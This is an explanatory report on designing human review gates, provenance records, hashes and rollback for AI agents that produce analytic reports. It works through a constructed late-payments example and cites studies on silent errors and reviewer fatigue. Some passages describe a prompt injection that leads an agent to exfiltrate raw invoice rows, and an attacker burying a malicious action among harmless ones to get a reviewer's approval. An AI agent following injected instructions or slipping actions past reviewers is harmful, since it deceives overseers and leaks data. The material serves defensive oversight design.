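# Human review, provenance records and rollback for AI agents that do analytic work

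## How agents do analytic work and how their errors spread

An AI agent is a large language model that works through a task in many steps and calls tools such as databases, code and email. The model only produces text. Separate software, called the harness, finds the tool calls in that text, runs them, returns the results to the model and usually logs the session. Companies and public bodies now give agents analytic work that a junior analyst might once have done: finding the data, writing the code, computing an answer and drafting the report. Other people then rely on the report, often without having seen any of the steps behind it. Human review, provenance records and rollback are ways to manage that reliance. In human review, an identified person approves the output before anyone uses it. Provenance records are the organisation's account of how the output was produced, and rollback lets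 the organisation undo or withdraw the output if it turns out to be wrong.

### From a question to a figure in circulation

A constructed example shows the sequence. No real organisation stands behind it, and the numbers are round enough to check by hand.

A finance manager asks an agent whether late payments by customers went up or down this year. To turn the question into a database query, the agent first decides which two years to compare and whether to compare annual totals or monthly averages. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) describes how data agents usually inspect schemas (the lists of tables and columns in a database), run Python or SQL, and turn the results into reports. Here, the agent finds a table of payments and a second table that assigns each payment to a reporting month, and it writes a query that joins the two. A join matches rows from different tables on a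 shared value. An inner join, a very common kind, keeps only the rows that have a match in the other table.

The harness runs the query and returns two totals. The model calculates the percentage change and writes a short report. The manager copies the report's main sentence into a briefing for the board, a dashboard reads the total from the table the agent saved, and a planner uses the same total as the starting point for next year's forecast. These three uses are all reuse, meaning any use of an agent's output beyond the session that made it.

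Customers in fact paid late 1,000 times a month last year and 1,050 times a month this year, a rise of 5%. But the second table is missing one month of this year, so the inner join discards that month's payments and the agent counts only eleven months.

| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual late payments | 12,000 | 12,600 | +5% |
| Late payments in the agent's report | 12,000 | 11,550 | −3.75% |

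The agent has the direction of change wrong, but nothing has crashed. The SQL is valid, the total is about the right size, and a finance manager might hope to see a small fall. If the agent had compared monthly averages, the missing month would not have affected the result (11,550 divided by eleven is 1,050), and the answer would have been right by luck. The join and the use of annual totals together produced the wrong figure, and a reader can't see either choice in the finished sentence.

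Reuse can also enlarge the error. Suppose the planner assumes that this year's change will repeat. The forecast is then about 11,117 late payments using the agent's figures and 13,230 using the true ones. The error has grown from 1,050 payments in the report to more than 2,100 in the forecast, and a reader of the forecast has no reason to suspect that a join caused it.

### Silent errors

A silent error is a wrong result that looks normal and comes with no sign of failure. The work continues after it, whereas a crash or a missing file stops the work and prompts someone to investigate.

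In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran the data-science agent DS-STAR on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. DS-STAR already verifies its own plans and results in repeated rounds, but it scored zero on 580 of the tasks. In 405 of those 580 runs (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking but incorrect result without reporting any failure. Only 84 tasks ended with nothing delivered.

The 69.8% is a share of the agent's failures, not of all its work. For people who rely on the agent's answers, a more useful figure from the same audit is that 41.8% of the substantive answers DS-STAR delivered were silently wrong. An organisation's own agents may not have the same rate, because benchmark designers choose hard tasks and the model in these runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was not among the strongest of 2026. People find such work hard too; human experts scored 0.768 out of 1 on KramaBench, one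 of the three benchmarks. The balance between silent and visible failures probably does carry over. Improving an agent may even make a larger share of its failures silent, and users get less practice in doubting an agent that rarely fails visibly. Yan and colleagues also built their own system, which searches the source files more carefully and adds checks at runtime. On the same tasks, it made 289 silent errors against DS-STAR's 405, but non-deliveries fell much more steeply, from 84 to 24.

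The researchers sorted the silent errors into five types. The most common was wrong scope or selection, where the agent works on the wrong part of the data. It affected 17.6% of delivered tasks. Wrong transformation, where the agent combines or reshapes the data incorrectly, affected 12.4%. Wrong calculations, wrong output and fabricated or unsupported data made up the remaining 12% or so. An organisation that guarded only against fabrication, which gets most of the public attention, would miss most of these errors.

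In one transformation fault, a task asked for two top-five rankings side by side, which should give a table of five rows, with first place next to first place and so on. The agent merged the two lists without a condition for pairing them, so the database returned every possible combination, a tidy table of 25 rows in which most of the pairings were meaningless. In another run, an inner join ran without an error but dropped one year of the data, which is the late-payments fault on a larger scale.

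Errors can also come from an agent's tools rather than from the agent itself. Tao and Yin built a test in which the tool runs properly but the agent receives an altered result. For example, an agent that asks which store had the highest revenue gets the right amount, $450,000, attached to the wrong store. Checking that the amount falls in a plausible range would not catch this error, because the amount is correct. Over 118 tasks, with a GPT model in three agent frameworks, success rates fell by 26 to 39 percentage points from the 92 to 99% achieved with clean tool output. The researchers left the source tables untouched, so the agents could have looked again. When the corruption recurred, some did look again and still adopted the wrong answer. The researchers planted every error, in tables of at most a dozen rows, so the study measures how agents respond to bad tool output but not how often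 real tools produce it.

Evidence from real operation is smaller in scale and messier. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one of them, a logging bug saved a web server's error page into a store of source material. The language model downstream treated the error text as news, wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models) and sent it to the user in a routine digest. The system's 4,286 automated tests kept passing through most of the incidents, and roughly 70% of the silent failures were found by a person who noticed something wrong in the output. That percentage is not a general detection rate, because Wu owns the system and could only count failures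 that somebody had eventually found. Tests would also miss the error in the late-payments case, because the code works and the mistake is in the assumption about the second table.

### Wrong analysis in print

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented case concerns a report by the consulting firm Deloitte. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the firm to review the IT system that automates welfare penalties, under a contract that CFO Dive puts at about A$440,000. Deloitte's final report is dated 4 July 2025. A reader, Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the fault and, according to Fortune (2025), alerted the press.

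The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations first heard of the problem from a journalist, whose list of errors appears in its *Documents released under FOI*. Deloitte had cited two books by the legal author Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages. Crawford confirmed that neither book exists. Deloitte also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title to support a point about software architecture. According to the journalist, Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. Fortune reports that Deloitte also included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

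Deloitte acknowledged that its staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that the tools had likely contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code. It complained that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references without mentioning AI as the cause, and demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive confirms that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, a little more than a fifth of the contract. After an internal review, Deloitte corrected the citations and the case summary but stood by its findings.

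Evidently nobody looked up these cited works and read the relevant passages before publication. A library search would have shown within minutes that the two Crawford books do not exist. The Carney article does exist, so someone would have had to read it to find that it does not support the claim.

A second Deloitte report, in Western Australia, had errors in its figures as well as its references. The state paid A$166,000 for the report, a cost-benefit analysis of merging three Perth universities. Deloitte disclosed this time that it had used generative AI to gather research, summarise and proofread (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). The report still cited sources that do not exist, which critics began to point out in October 2026, starting with a post on Reddit. Guardian Australia then found wrong sums in the appendix. Two costs of one merger option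 added up to A$659 million, but Deloitte had given the total as A$399 million. Nobody has established whether AI made that mistake. A reviewer could have caught it by redoing the addition, but not by checking only the references.

By the time these faults surfaced, others had already repeated the report's main result. On 12 October, Times Higher Education's *Western Australia merger ‘could pay for itself 16 times over’* (2026) put the benefits in its headline. Ten days later, its *Revise and resubmit* (2026) covered the government's demand for changes. The government has since passed on an assurance that the errors do not affect the modelling or the findings, but has still asked for its money back. The assurance may well be correct, but anyone who took the sixteenfold figure from the first headline would need to see the second story to know that the report had been questioned.

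Outsiders did the checking in both of these cases, and a British case suggests that a senior signature would not have solved the problem. On 24 October 2025 West Midlands Police gave a written report on the risks of a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv to Birmingham's safety advisory group, a body that advises on the safety of large public events. The most senior level of the force had approved the report. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, found that it referred to a 2023 match against West Ham that never took place. The chief constable denied that the force had used AI for the report, but another interviewee told the inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

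The people whose job was to check had no part in the approval. Some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and Cooke concluded that the force did not properly validate everything it relied on. One officer told the inspectors that the force had then drawn its key media messages from the same document. Copilot accounts for only one of the eight inaccuracies that Cooke lists, and several of the others are exaggerations of what Dutch police had reported. The advisory group had already recommended a ban on away fans eight days earlier. So the invented match is rather good evidence that approval is a poor safeguard when nobody opens the sources, though it is weak evidence of how AI affected the decision on the ban. South Africa's Cabinet likewise approved a draft national AI policy in March 2026. According to IT-Online, the responsible minister later withdrew it, blaming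 AI-generated citations that nobody had properly verified.

### Four controls

Each of the four main controls would have acted on the late-payments error at a different stage. A review gate is a point in a workflow that an output cannot pass until a person approves it. It would have kept the 3.75% fall out of the briefing while someone asked whether the year was complete. An evidence packet gives that person each claim with the source, query or code that supports it, so the annual total would have come with a monthly table of only eleven rows. A provenance record stores which data, models, steps and people produced an output. An analyst who doubted the figure months later could use it to rerun the join and find the missing month. Rollback returns a system to its state before the agent's action, which would restore the dashboard's table and remove the wrong total from the forecast's inputs.

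How well the review gate works depends heavily on what is in the reviewer's packet. A reviewer who receives only the sentence "late payments fell by 3.75%" can check only whether it is plausible, which it is. Even with the monthly table, some reviewers will miss the gap. Rolling back the database does not change the board members' copies of the briefing, which they have read and may have acted on. The organisation has to tell them the figure was wrong, so it needs to know who received the briefing.

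## Deciding which outputs and actions need approval

An organisation has to choose which agent outputs need a reviewer's approval, because if it sent everything to review, the queue would soon hold more than anyone could read with care. The choice depends mostly on where an output goes next. A wrong total may do serious harm in a board briefing but almost none if a manager glances at it and discards it.

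### From points of reuse to review tiers

The procedure starts with a list of every place the output is reused, which for the late-payments figure means the board briefing, the dashboard and the planner's forecast. It helps to ask the people who use the output as well as the team that runs the agent, since the planner may be reading a saved table that nobody thought of as published.

Someone who knows the work then rates each use on how serious an error would be, how easily the output can be checked and how well the organisation could undo the effects (a later section sorts actions by reversibility). These ratings determine the use's tier, which sets whether a person reviews every output, a random sample or none.

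| Use of the late-payments answer | Cost of an error | Ease of checking | Can the organisation undo it? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board briefing | High | Easy with monthly counts | No, members have read it | Full |
| Starting point for the forecast | High if budgets follow it | Hard once other assumptions are mixed in | Partly | Full |
| Dashboard total | Medium | Easy with monthly counts | Yes, by restoring the table | Sampled |
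| Manager's own first look | Low | Easy | Yes | None |

A figure's rating depends on how it is used. If a manager takes a figure produced for a first look and pastes it into a briefing, the figure moves to the top tier and needs review before the briefing goes out.

Extra review of outputs that are hard to check only adds delay if the reviewer can't find the errors. It is usually better to make the output easier to check, for instance by requiring monthly counts beside every annual total, or to keep it out of uses where an error would do serious harm.

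*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, similarly proposes letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending a person anything high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. Novelty is a useful addition, because an agent's first query on an unfamiliar table probably belongs a tier higher than its fiftieth. Confidence is a weaker guide, because the report lists misstated confidence among the common faults of language models.

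### Single actions, whole plans and finished outputs

A reviewer can approve the agent's plan before it starts, single actions while it works, or the output when it has finished. In the late-payments case, each would have exposed a different part of the error. A careful manager could have seen from the plan that the agent meant to compare annual totals, and asked for monthly averages instead. Nobody could have seen at that stage that a month was missing, because the agent had not yet queried the table. A request to approve the query would have shown a valid inner join. The missing month would have been visible only in the finished output, and only if that included the monthly counts.

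In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. People who took part in planning and execution could repair imperfect plans and fix mistakes as the agent worked. But taking part did not help them judge when to trust the result, and plausible plans probably misled some of them into trusting an agent that was wrong. In some tasks their edits made the plan worse. Plan approval is therefore a reasonable way to settle the question and the scope, but it is a poor check on whether the answer is right.

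When approval comes only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five steps that succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time, so the chance that all five are right is about 32%. The paper's model balances the time a person spends confirming steps against the time spent tracing and redoing a mistake, and it puts checkpoints closer together where the agent is less reliable. In the example, once the user has confirmed step one, the best next checks come after steps two, three and five.

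In an experiment with 48 people supervising a simulated agent, these checkpoints cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The model relies on users being able to tell whether a step is right when they look at it. Silent errors make this harder, and in the researchers' pilot, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

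Approving individual actions makes most sense just before something leaves the organisation's control, such as an email to a customer. But the reviewer sees only one step at a time, and permitted steps can add up to a result nobody would have approved. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, which the agent follows by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool and recipient are both allowed and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would break the user's instruction to share only totals.

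An agent can also expose sensitive data without an attacker. If it has permission to read customer accounts, join tables and update a dashboard that all staff can open, it can publish a list of the customers who pay late.

Hossain and colleagues propose approval by consequence, in which the reviewer sees the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action that will run, and one statement of what that action would do given everything before it (for example, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows"). The statement comes with links to the recorded events behind it. The researchers tested this on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four screens, who each made twelve decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

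| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with its exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the history at all. Arranging it by consequence reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain because the interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several intermediate steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether or not the history was arranged by consequence. Unsafe requests are also far rarer in real reviews than the one in two used here,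 which may make reviewers less watchful.

The software behind the screen tracks which files derive from which, and it did better on its own. When it could block actions itself, successful attacks against one agent fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, and completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. Software should enforce any restriction definite enough for it to check, which leaves the reviewer more time for cases that need judgement.

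### Rules written in advance

Deciding in advance which actions need approval seems like an easy way to reduce the number of requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with US adults who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

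One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let 8 of the actions through and sent the other 10, including all the overreach, to the participant for a decision. People in the third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). That result comes from the 94 people in the initial randomised sample, only 16 of whom wrote rules. Yan then recruited more people for the rule-writing group only. With all 113 participants, the gap is 20.1 points, but the comparison is no longer fully randomised.

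The participants' choice of rules explains much of the result. Of the 140 rules in the full sample, 114 were "ask", which postponed the decision until the action came up. People usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, they approved 133, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. A "never" rule on private information would have blocked two overreach actions without interfering with the day's tasks, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Requests fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but total time, including rule-writing, did not reliably fall. People in all three groups felt equally in control.

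Yan's participants were lay users with nothing of their own at stake, and the trial compared whole designs, so it can't show why the rule-writers approved more. It isn't evidence against an organisation fixing its tiers centrally, but it is a warning about tiers that leave the decision to be made case by case. "Ask someone if it seems risky" is an "ask" rule because someone must still judge the risk each time, whereas "review every figure that goes to the board" settles in advance what needs review.

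### The break-even rule

Assigning a tier by judgement is often good enough. Where the stakes justify some arithmetic, four quantities settle whether a review is worth its cost:

- *p*, the probability that the output contains an error that matters;
- *d*, the share of such errors that the reviewer catches;
- *L*, the loss if an error gets through;
- *c*, the cost of the review.

Without review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With review, the organisation pays *c* and still bears the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Review is the cheaper option when

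*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose 5% of reports like the late-payments one are wrong, a wrong one costs £20,000, and a review costs £150, including the delay and the work of preparing the evidence packet. The expected loss without review is £1,000 per report. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors saves £600 on average, four times what the review costs. If the reviewer catches only 10%, the average saving is £100, less than the review costs. A reviewer who sees only the report's main sentence may well catch only about 10%. Review breaks even at a catch rate of *d* = 0.15, so improving the packet can matter more than adding reviewers.

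The rule leaves out the cost of repairing a caught error, which should be subtracted from *L*, and the cost of false alarms. It also needs a separate *p* for each kind of task, because an average across all of an agent's work can hide a kind of report that goes wrong one time in four. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) starts from the observation that AI reliability varies across products, customer segments and task types, and that a firm does not know it before deployment.

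When reviewers don't have time for every worthwhile review, the organisation can rank outputs by *p* × *d* × *L* divided by *c*. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ranking, by "review value", which uses ease of repair in place of *d*. The test used 720 answers, half of them with planted errors, and allowed review of only 144. Ranking by suspicion alone and ranking by review value both filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers. But about 102 of the wrong answers in the review-value queue had a definite correction in the source data, compared with only about 43 in the suspicion queue.

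Park and colleagues gave a low repair score to answers that overstate the scope of their evidence, and at this budget the value ranking left all of them unreviewed. This weakness matters for analytic work because the nearest equivalent in the audit of the DS-STAR agent, wrong scope or selection, was the most common silent error. A reviewer who finds an error without an obvious correction can still block the output. An organisation should therefore set *d* by what the reviewer can detect, whether or not the error is easy to repair.

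### One reviewer and sixty outputs

Suppose an organisation's agents produce 60 outputs a day for reuse, and one reviewer has 360 minutes a day to check them. Each output's packet takes 20 minutes to review, so the reviewer can check 18. Reviewing all 60 would take 1,200 minutes, which would require more than three reviewers. The plan below keeps *p* at 5% and *d* at 0.6, and assumes a loss for each tier.

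| Tier | Outputs a day | Reviewed | Minutes | Loss from an error | Average saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 10 | 200 | £20,000 | £600 |
| Medium | 20 | 5 | 100 | £4,000 | £120 |
| Low | 30 | 3 | 60 | £500 | £15 |
| Total | 60 | 18 | 360 | | |

An alternative is to give all 60 outputs six minutes each. The share of errors this would catch depends on how detection improves with review time. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses a curve from search theory in which each further minute finds a constant fraction of the remaining errors. If 20 minutes catch 60% of errors, six minutes catch about 24%. The reviewer would find more errors in total than under the plan, because they would check many more outputs, but most of those errors would cost little. This would avoid about £3,500 in losses a day, compared with £6,600 under the plan.

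At £150 a review, only the high tier pays for itself item by item. The eight sampled reviews are for gathering information. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) points out that AI errors are correlated across cases, while people's errors are idiosyncratic, and recommends full review of a random fraction. The missing month is a correlated error, since every query that joins the same table loses the same month. If it affects four of the 20 medium outputs, a random sample of five has a 72% chance of including at least one of them, and a reviewer with *d* = 0.6 has about a 49% chance of catching the error that day and a 74% chance over two days. One catch should then lead the team to every other output that used the table. The sample has to be random because silent errors don't make outputs look odd.

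Sampling also shows when a tier needs a different level of review. Reviewing every medium-tier output would be worthwhile once more than 6.25% of them were wrong.

This plan has no slack. If twelve high-risk outputs arrive one day, the reviewer has to drop two of the eight sampled reviews, and if eighteen arrive, there is no time for sampling. Reid and colleagues advise setting a maximum load per reviewer for each tier and deciding beforehand what to do when it is exceeded. The organisation can hold outputs back, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers, but it should not let the reviewer speed up to keep pace.

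*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows in a simulation that reviewing every action can let through more dangerous actions than reviewing only some, if the reviewer becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. A filter decides which of 125 agent actions go to a reviewer, who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. Sending every action to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while the best filter setting sent 64% of actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. When the reviewer's reliability began to fall only after 50 reviews, the best setting sent 72% of actions, and reviewing all of them was again worse.

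Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. Under a policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the policy sent only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

The study had no human participants. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and the finding that full review can be worse follows from that assumption, so the percentages are not a guide to staffing. The curve also starts with a reviewer who makes no mistakes, which is optimistic. Still, some decline with load is well documented (a later section gives measurements of approval fatigue in people), and any organisation whose reviewers tire will have a point beyond which another request does more harm than good.

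### When review may be skipped

The break-even rule also shows when to stop reviewing. With *L* at £20,000, *c* at £150 and *d* at 0.6, review costs more than it saves once *p* falls below 1.25%. The organisation has to estimate *p* by auditing outputs, and a run of clean audits is weaker evidence of a low *p* than people tend to think.

Suppose an auditor checks *n* outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Unless *n* is small, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The bound is still nearly 10% after 30 outputs with no errors, and falls to about 2.1% after 140.

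The figure of 140 comes from an experiment in Lijo's paper. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short briefs from US quarterly filings, each with nine figures (revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies). Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger model, reviewed the drafts, and no human reviewers took part. The reviewer's instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, so it saves time when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error, and about 67 clean audits are enough to show that the rate is lower. The drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Lijo concludes that, given those times, the organisation could have skipped the review.

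That conclusion depends on treating the 140 briefs as independent, which Lijo admits is generous, because they came from only 20 sets of filings. If briefs from the same filings tended to be right or wrong together, the evidence would be closer to 20 audits than 140, and the bound would be closer to 14%. An organisation that audits many reports from one database has the same problem.

In another part of the experiment, Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of 40 draft briefs. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when it was told the true rate. When told the rate was 3%, it made an average of seven fewer lookups per brief, made none in 29 of the 40 reviews, and let wrong figures through in 22.5% of the briefs. Under the time values set in the instructions, understating the error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of losses from missed errors.

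The reviewer still corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so it had not become worse at spotting errors. It had applied the break-even rule correctly, but to a false value of *p*. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% unverified and then checked nothing. The study tested only one model, with its costs written into its instructions, so it is unclear how far the result applies to people. But an organisation that configures an AI reviewer this way should expect it to check only as much as the error rate in its instructions justifies.

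The 3/*n* rule also holds only if an audit finds every error. An ordinary review with *d* = 0.6 misses four in ten, so if *n* such reviews find no errors, the bound is 5/*n*. To show that the £20,000 reports fall below the 1.25% threshold, the organisation needs about 240 thorough audits or 400 ordinary reviews that find no errors. At ten high-risk reports a day, 400 reviews take 40 working days, or longer if the reports are of several kinds that need separate counts. Finding one error in *n* thorough audits raises the bound from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*.

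The count of clean reports restarts whenever the model, instructions or source data change. A run of 400 clean late-payments reports would not have protected against errors once the second table lost a month of data.

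## Naming the reviewer and recording the decision

The late-payments report is going to the board, so it needs full review. The finance manager asked the question and knows what the answer is for, but seems a poor choice of reviewer. The manager was hoping for a small fall and has never looked at the table that assigns payments to months.

### What the reviewer needs

A named reviewer is the identified person who approves or rejects an output and whose decision the organisation records. Recording a name is easy, but the reviewer is useful only if they also know the subject, have nothing to gain from approval, have enough time, can open the sources and are free to reject the output.

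Knowing the subject often means knowing the data, and senior people may not know it. A credit-control analyst who works with the payments tables every week would expect twelve months of data and probably notice if there were only eleven. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also recommends domain expertise. It gives the example of people who have an agent write software but lack the engineering knowledge to review the code.

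IMDA's framework also describes how PwC Singapore divides responsibility for agents that draft research and analysis for internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for the system's fitness for purpose and for proper human oversight. The team that built the system is responsible for its models and guardrails. Subject specialists check each draft for accuracy, completeness and agreement with the firm's methods before anyone relies on it. The division is sensible, but PwC groups those specialists with the system's end users, and a reviewer who needs the draft by a deadline has a reason to approve it even if it is flawed.

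The reviewer of a top-tier output should not be the person who requested it, a member of the team that runs the agent, or anyone whose targets depend on the figure. In a small organisation, the only independent person may be an analyst from another department who doesn't know the tables. Two people can then share the review, with one checking the data and the other the conclusion.

Some evidence on how review time affects decisions comes from patent offices. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research on examiners whose promotions reduce the hours they get for each application. After promotion they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are on average less valid. Promoted examiners are presumably no less able than before, so the shorter time is the likelier cause. Naito also calculates that if the reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed staff postpones overload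 by only 2.6 years. That calculation is meant for places like patent offices, where anyone can submit, whereas an organisation that owns the agents can reduce the load by running them less.

Access means permission to open the tables and rerun the query, which an analyst may lack if the payments data are confidential. Without it, the reviewer can check only the agent's account of the data. The reviewer must also be able to reject the work even when a deadline is close. A director who overrules the reviewer should record that as a separate decision under their own name and leave the reviewer's rejection on the record.

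### From submission to release

Suppose the organisation chooses Ruth Calder, a credit-control analyst who doesn't report to the finance manager. The gate then works as follows.

| Step | What happens to the late-payments report |
|---|---|
| Submission | On Monday at 09:00 the harness saves a fixed copy of the report and its evidence packet |
| Assignment | The gate sends both to Calder, with a deadline of noon on Tuesday |
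| Decision | Calder approves the report, edits it, asks for changes or rejects it |
| Timeout | If noon passes without a decision, the report stays blocked |
| Escalation | The gate passes the request to Calder's named deputy, with a new deadline |
| Release | Software confirms that the file is the one Calder approved and adds it to the board papers |

The form of the decision can vary with the risk. IMDA suggests a simple yes or no for straightforward actions, editing for something like an agent's plan, and a written justification for high-risk decisions. Writing a reason is worth the minute it takes because it helps a later reader judge how carefully the reviewer looked. "Monthly counts complete for both years" identifies what the reviewer checked, while "looks fine" suggests the reviewer may not have checked anything in particular.

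If Calder corrects the total herself, she becomes a co-author of the report, and nobody independent has checked her correction. For a top-tier output, it is safer to send the report back to the agent or have a second person approve the edited version.

A reviewer's silence at the deadline is no evidence that a report is right, because the reviewer may be ill, on leave or overloaded. Letting the report through anyway so that the board papers can close means that fewer errors are caught. If a reviewer catches 60% of errors but 30% of reports go out unread, the overall catch rate is 42%. For the £20,000 reports in the earlier example, the average loss avoided falls from £600 to £420 per report. The organisation's records will also include approvals that nobody gave, and anyone who wants to push through a doubtful figure can submit it on a busy day.

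IMDA recommends denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. If the board can't wait for a review, a manager can still release the figure marked "not reviewed" and record their name with the decision.

Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* documents a feature that holds an agent's output for human review. Airflow is open-source software that runs data work as a chain of tasks. When review is switched on, the agent's task stores its first output and opens a review request. In version 3.3 and later, the task then waits and takes up no computing slot, so a review can last for hours without holding up other work. When the reviewer answers, Airflow schedules the task again and it resumes with the answer.

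If the reviewer approves, the task returns its output for the next task to use. If the reviewer requests changes, the model receives the comments and writes a new version. By default, the reviewer sees at most five versions and has to approve or reject the fifth. The task fails if the reviewer rejects the output or doesn't decide before the time limit expires, so a later task that publishes the report won't start if it depends on this one's success.

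An organisation that adopts this gate still has some work to do:

- None of Airflow's documented outcomes passes a late request to a deputy, and the time limit itself is optional.
- A reviewer can approve from a general page of pending actions, but only the separate chat page shows the output, so it is possible to approve a report without opening it.
- If the task has automatic retries, a rejection leads Airflow to drop the recorded feedback, ask the model for a new first output and begin the review again.

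Resubmitting a rejected report to new reviewers gives an error more chances to get through. Suppose every new version repeats the same error and goes to a different reviewer, each with a 60% chance of catching it. The chance that at least one of the first three reviewers misses it is about 78%. A rejected report should be resubmitted only with the earlier rejection attached, and preferably to the same reviewer.

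### One approval for one version

Calder's approval means little if someone can change the report afterwards. The usual safeguard is a hash, a short string of characters that software computes from a file. Changing even one digit in the file produces a different hash. If the gate stores the hash with the approval, the release software can recompute it and reject any file whose hash doesn't match.

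On Monday afternoon Calder sees that this year has only eleven monthly counts and asks for changes. The agent reruns the query using the payment dates themselves, which restores the missing month, and reports a rise of 5%. Calder approves this second version on Tuesday morning.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Late-payments report, version 2, hash beginning 4be1 |
| Evidence packet | Version 2, hash beginning a097 |
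| Reviewer | Ruth Calder, credit-control analyst, signed in to her own account |
| Time | 13 January 2026, 10:42 GMT |
| Meaning of the signature | Approval, after checking both years' monthly counts against the payments table |
| Conditions | Board briefing only; no use in the forecast until the month table is complete |

At eleven o'clock the finance manager changes "rose by 5%" to "was broadly stable". The file now has a different hash, so the approval no longer covers it, and the gate puts the report back in Calder's queue. Correcting a comma would have the same effect, and so might exporting the report to PDF again, because the file can include its creation time. Making the last cosmetic changes before review avoids this problem. An exception for minor edits would require someone to judge which edits are minor, and changing a single word, such as "fell" to "rose", can reverse a finding.

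Airflow uses a similar check for change requests. It stores each request with a hash of the output that the reviewer read. If the task fails and runs again, Airflow reapplies the comments only when the new run reproduces that output, and otherwise asks the reviewer again. The documented record of a decision has fields only for the action, the feedback and the round, so an organisation would have to make sure that it also keeps the reviewer's name, the time and the hash of the approved version.

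A hash can't track a sentence that someone copies into another document. The board briefing is a separate file with its own hash, so whoever approves it has to compare its sentence on late payments with version 2 and read Calder's conditions. The dashboard's table needs its own approval for the same reason.

The same binding works for actions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm whose agent may email an attachment to an outsider only under a permission that a signed-in person has approved beforehand. The permission names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. In the example, one email has a permission that matches what the mail gateway delivered. A second email breaks the firm's policy because no permission covers it, even though the agent's log shows that someone clicked "confirm" in the chat window. Zhao acknowledges that even a complete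 set of records can't show what the approver understood.

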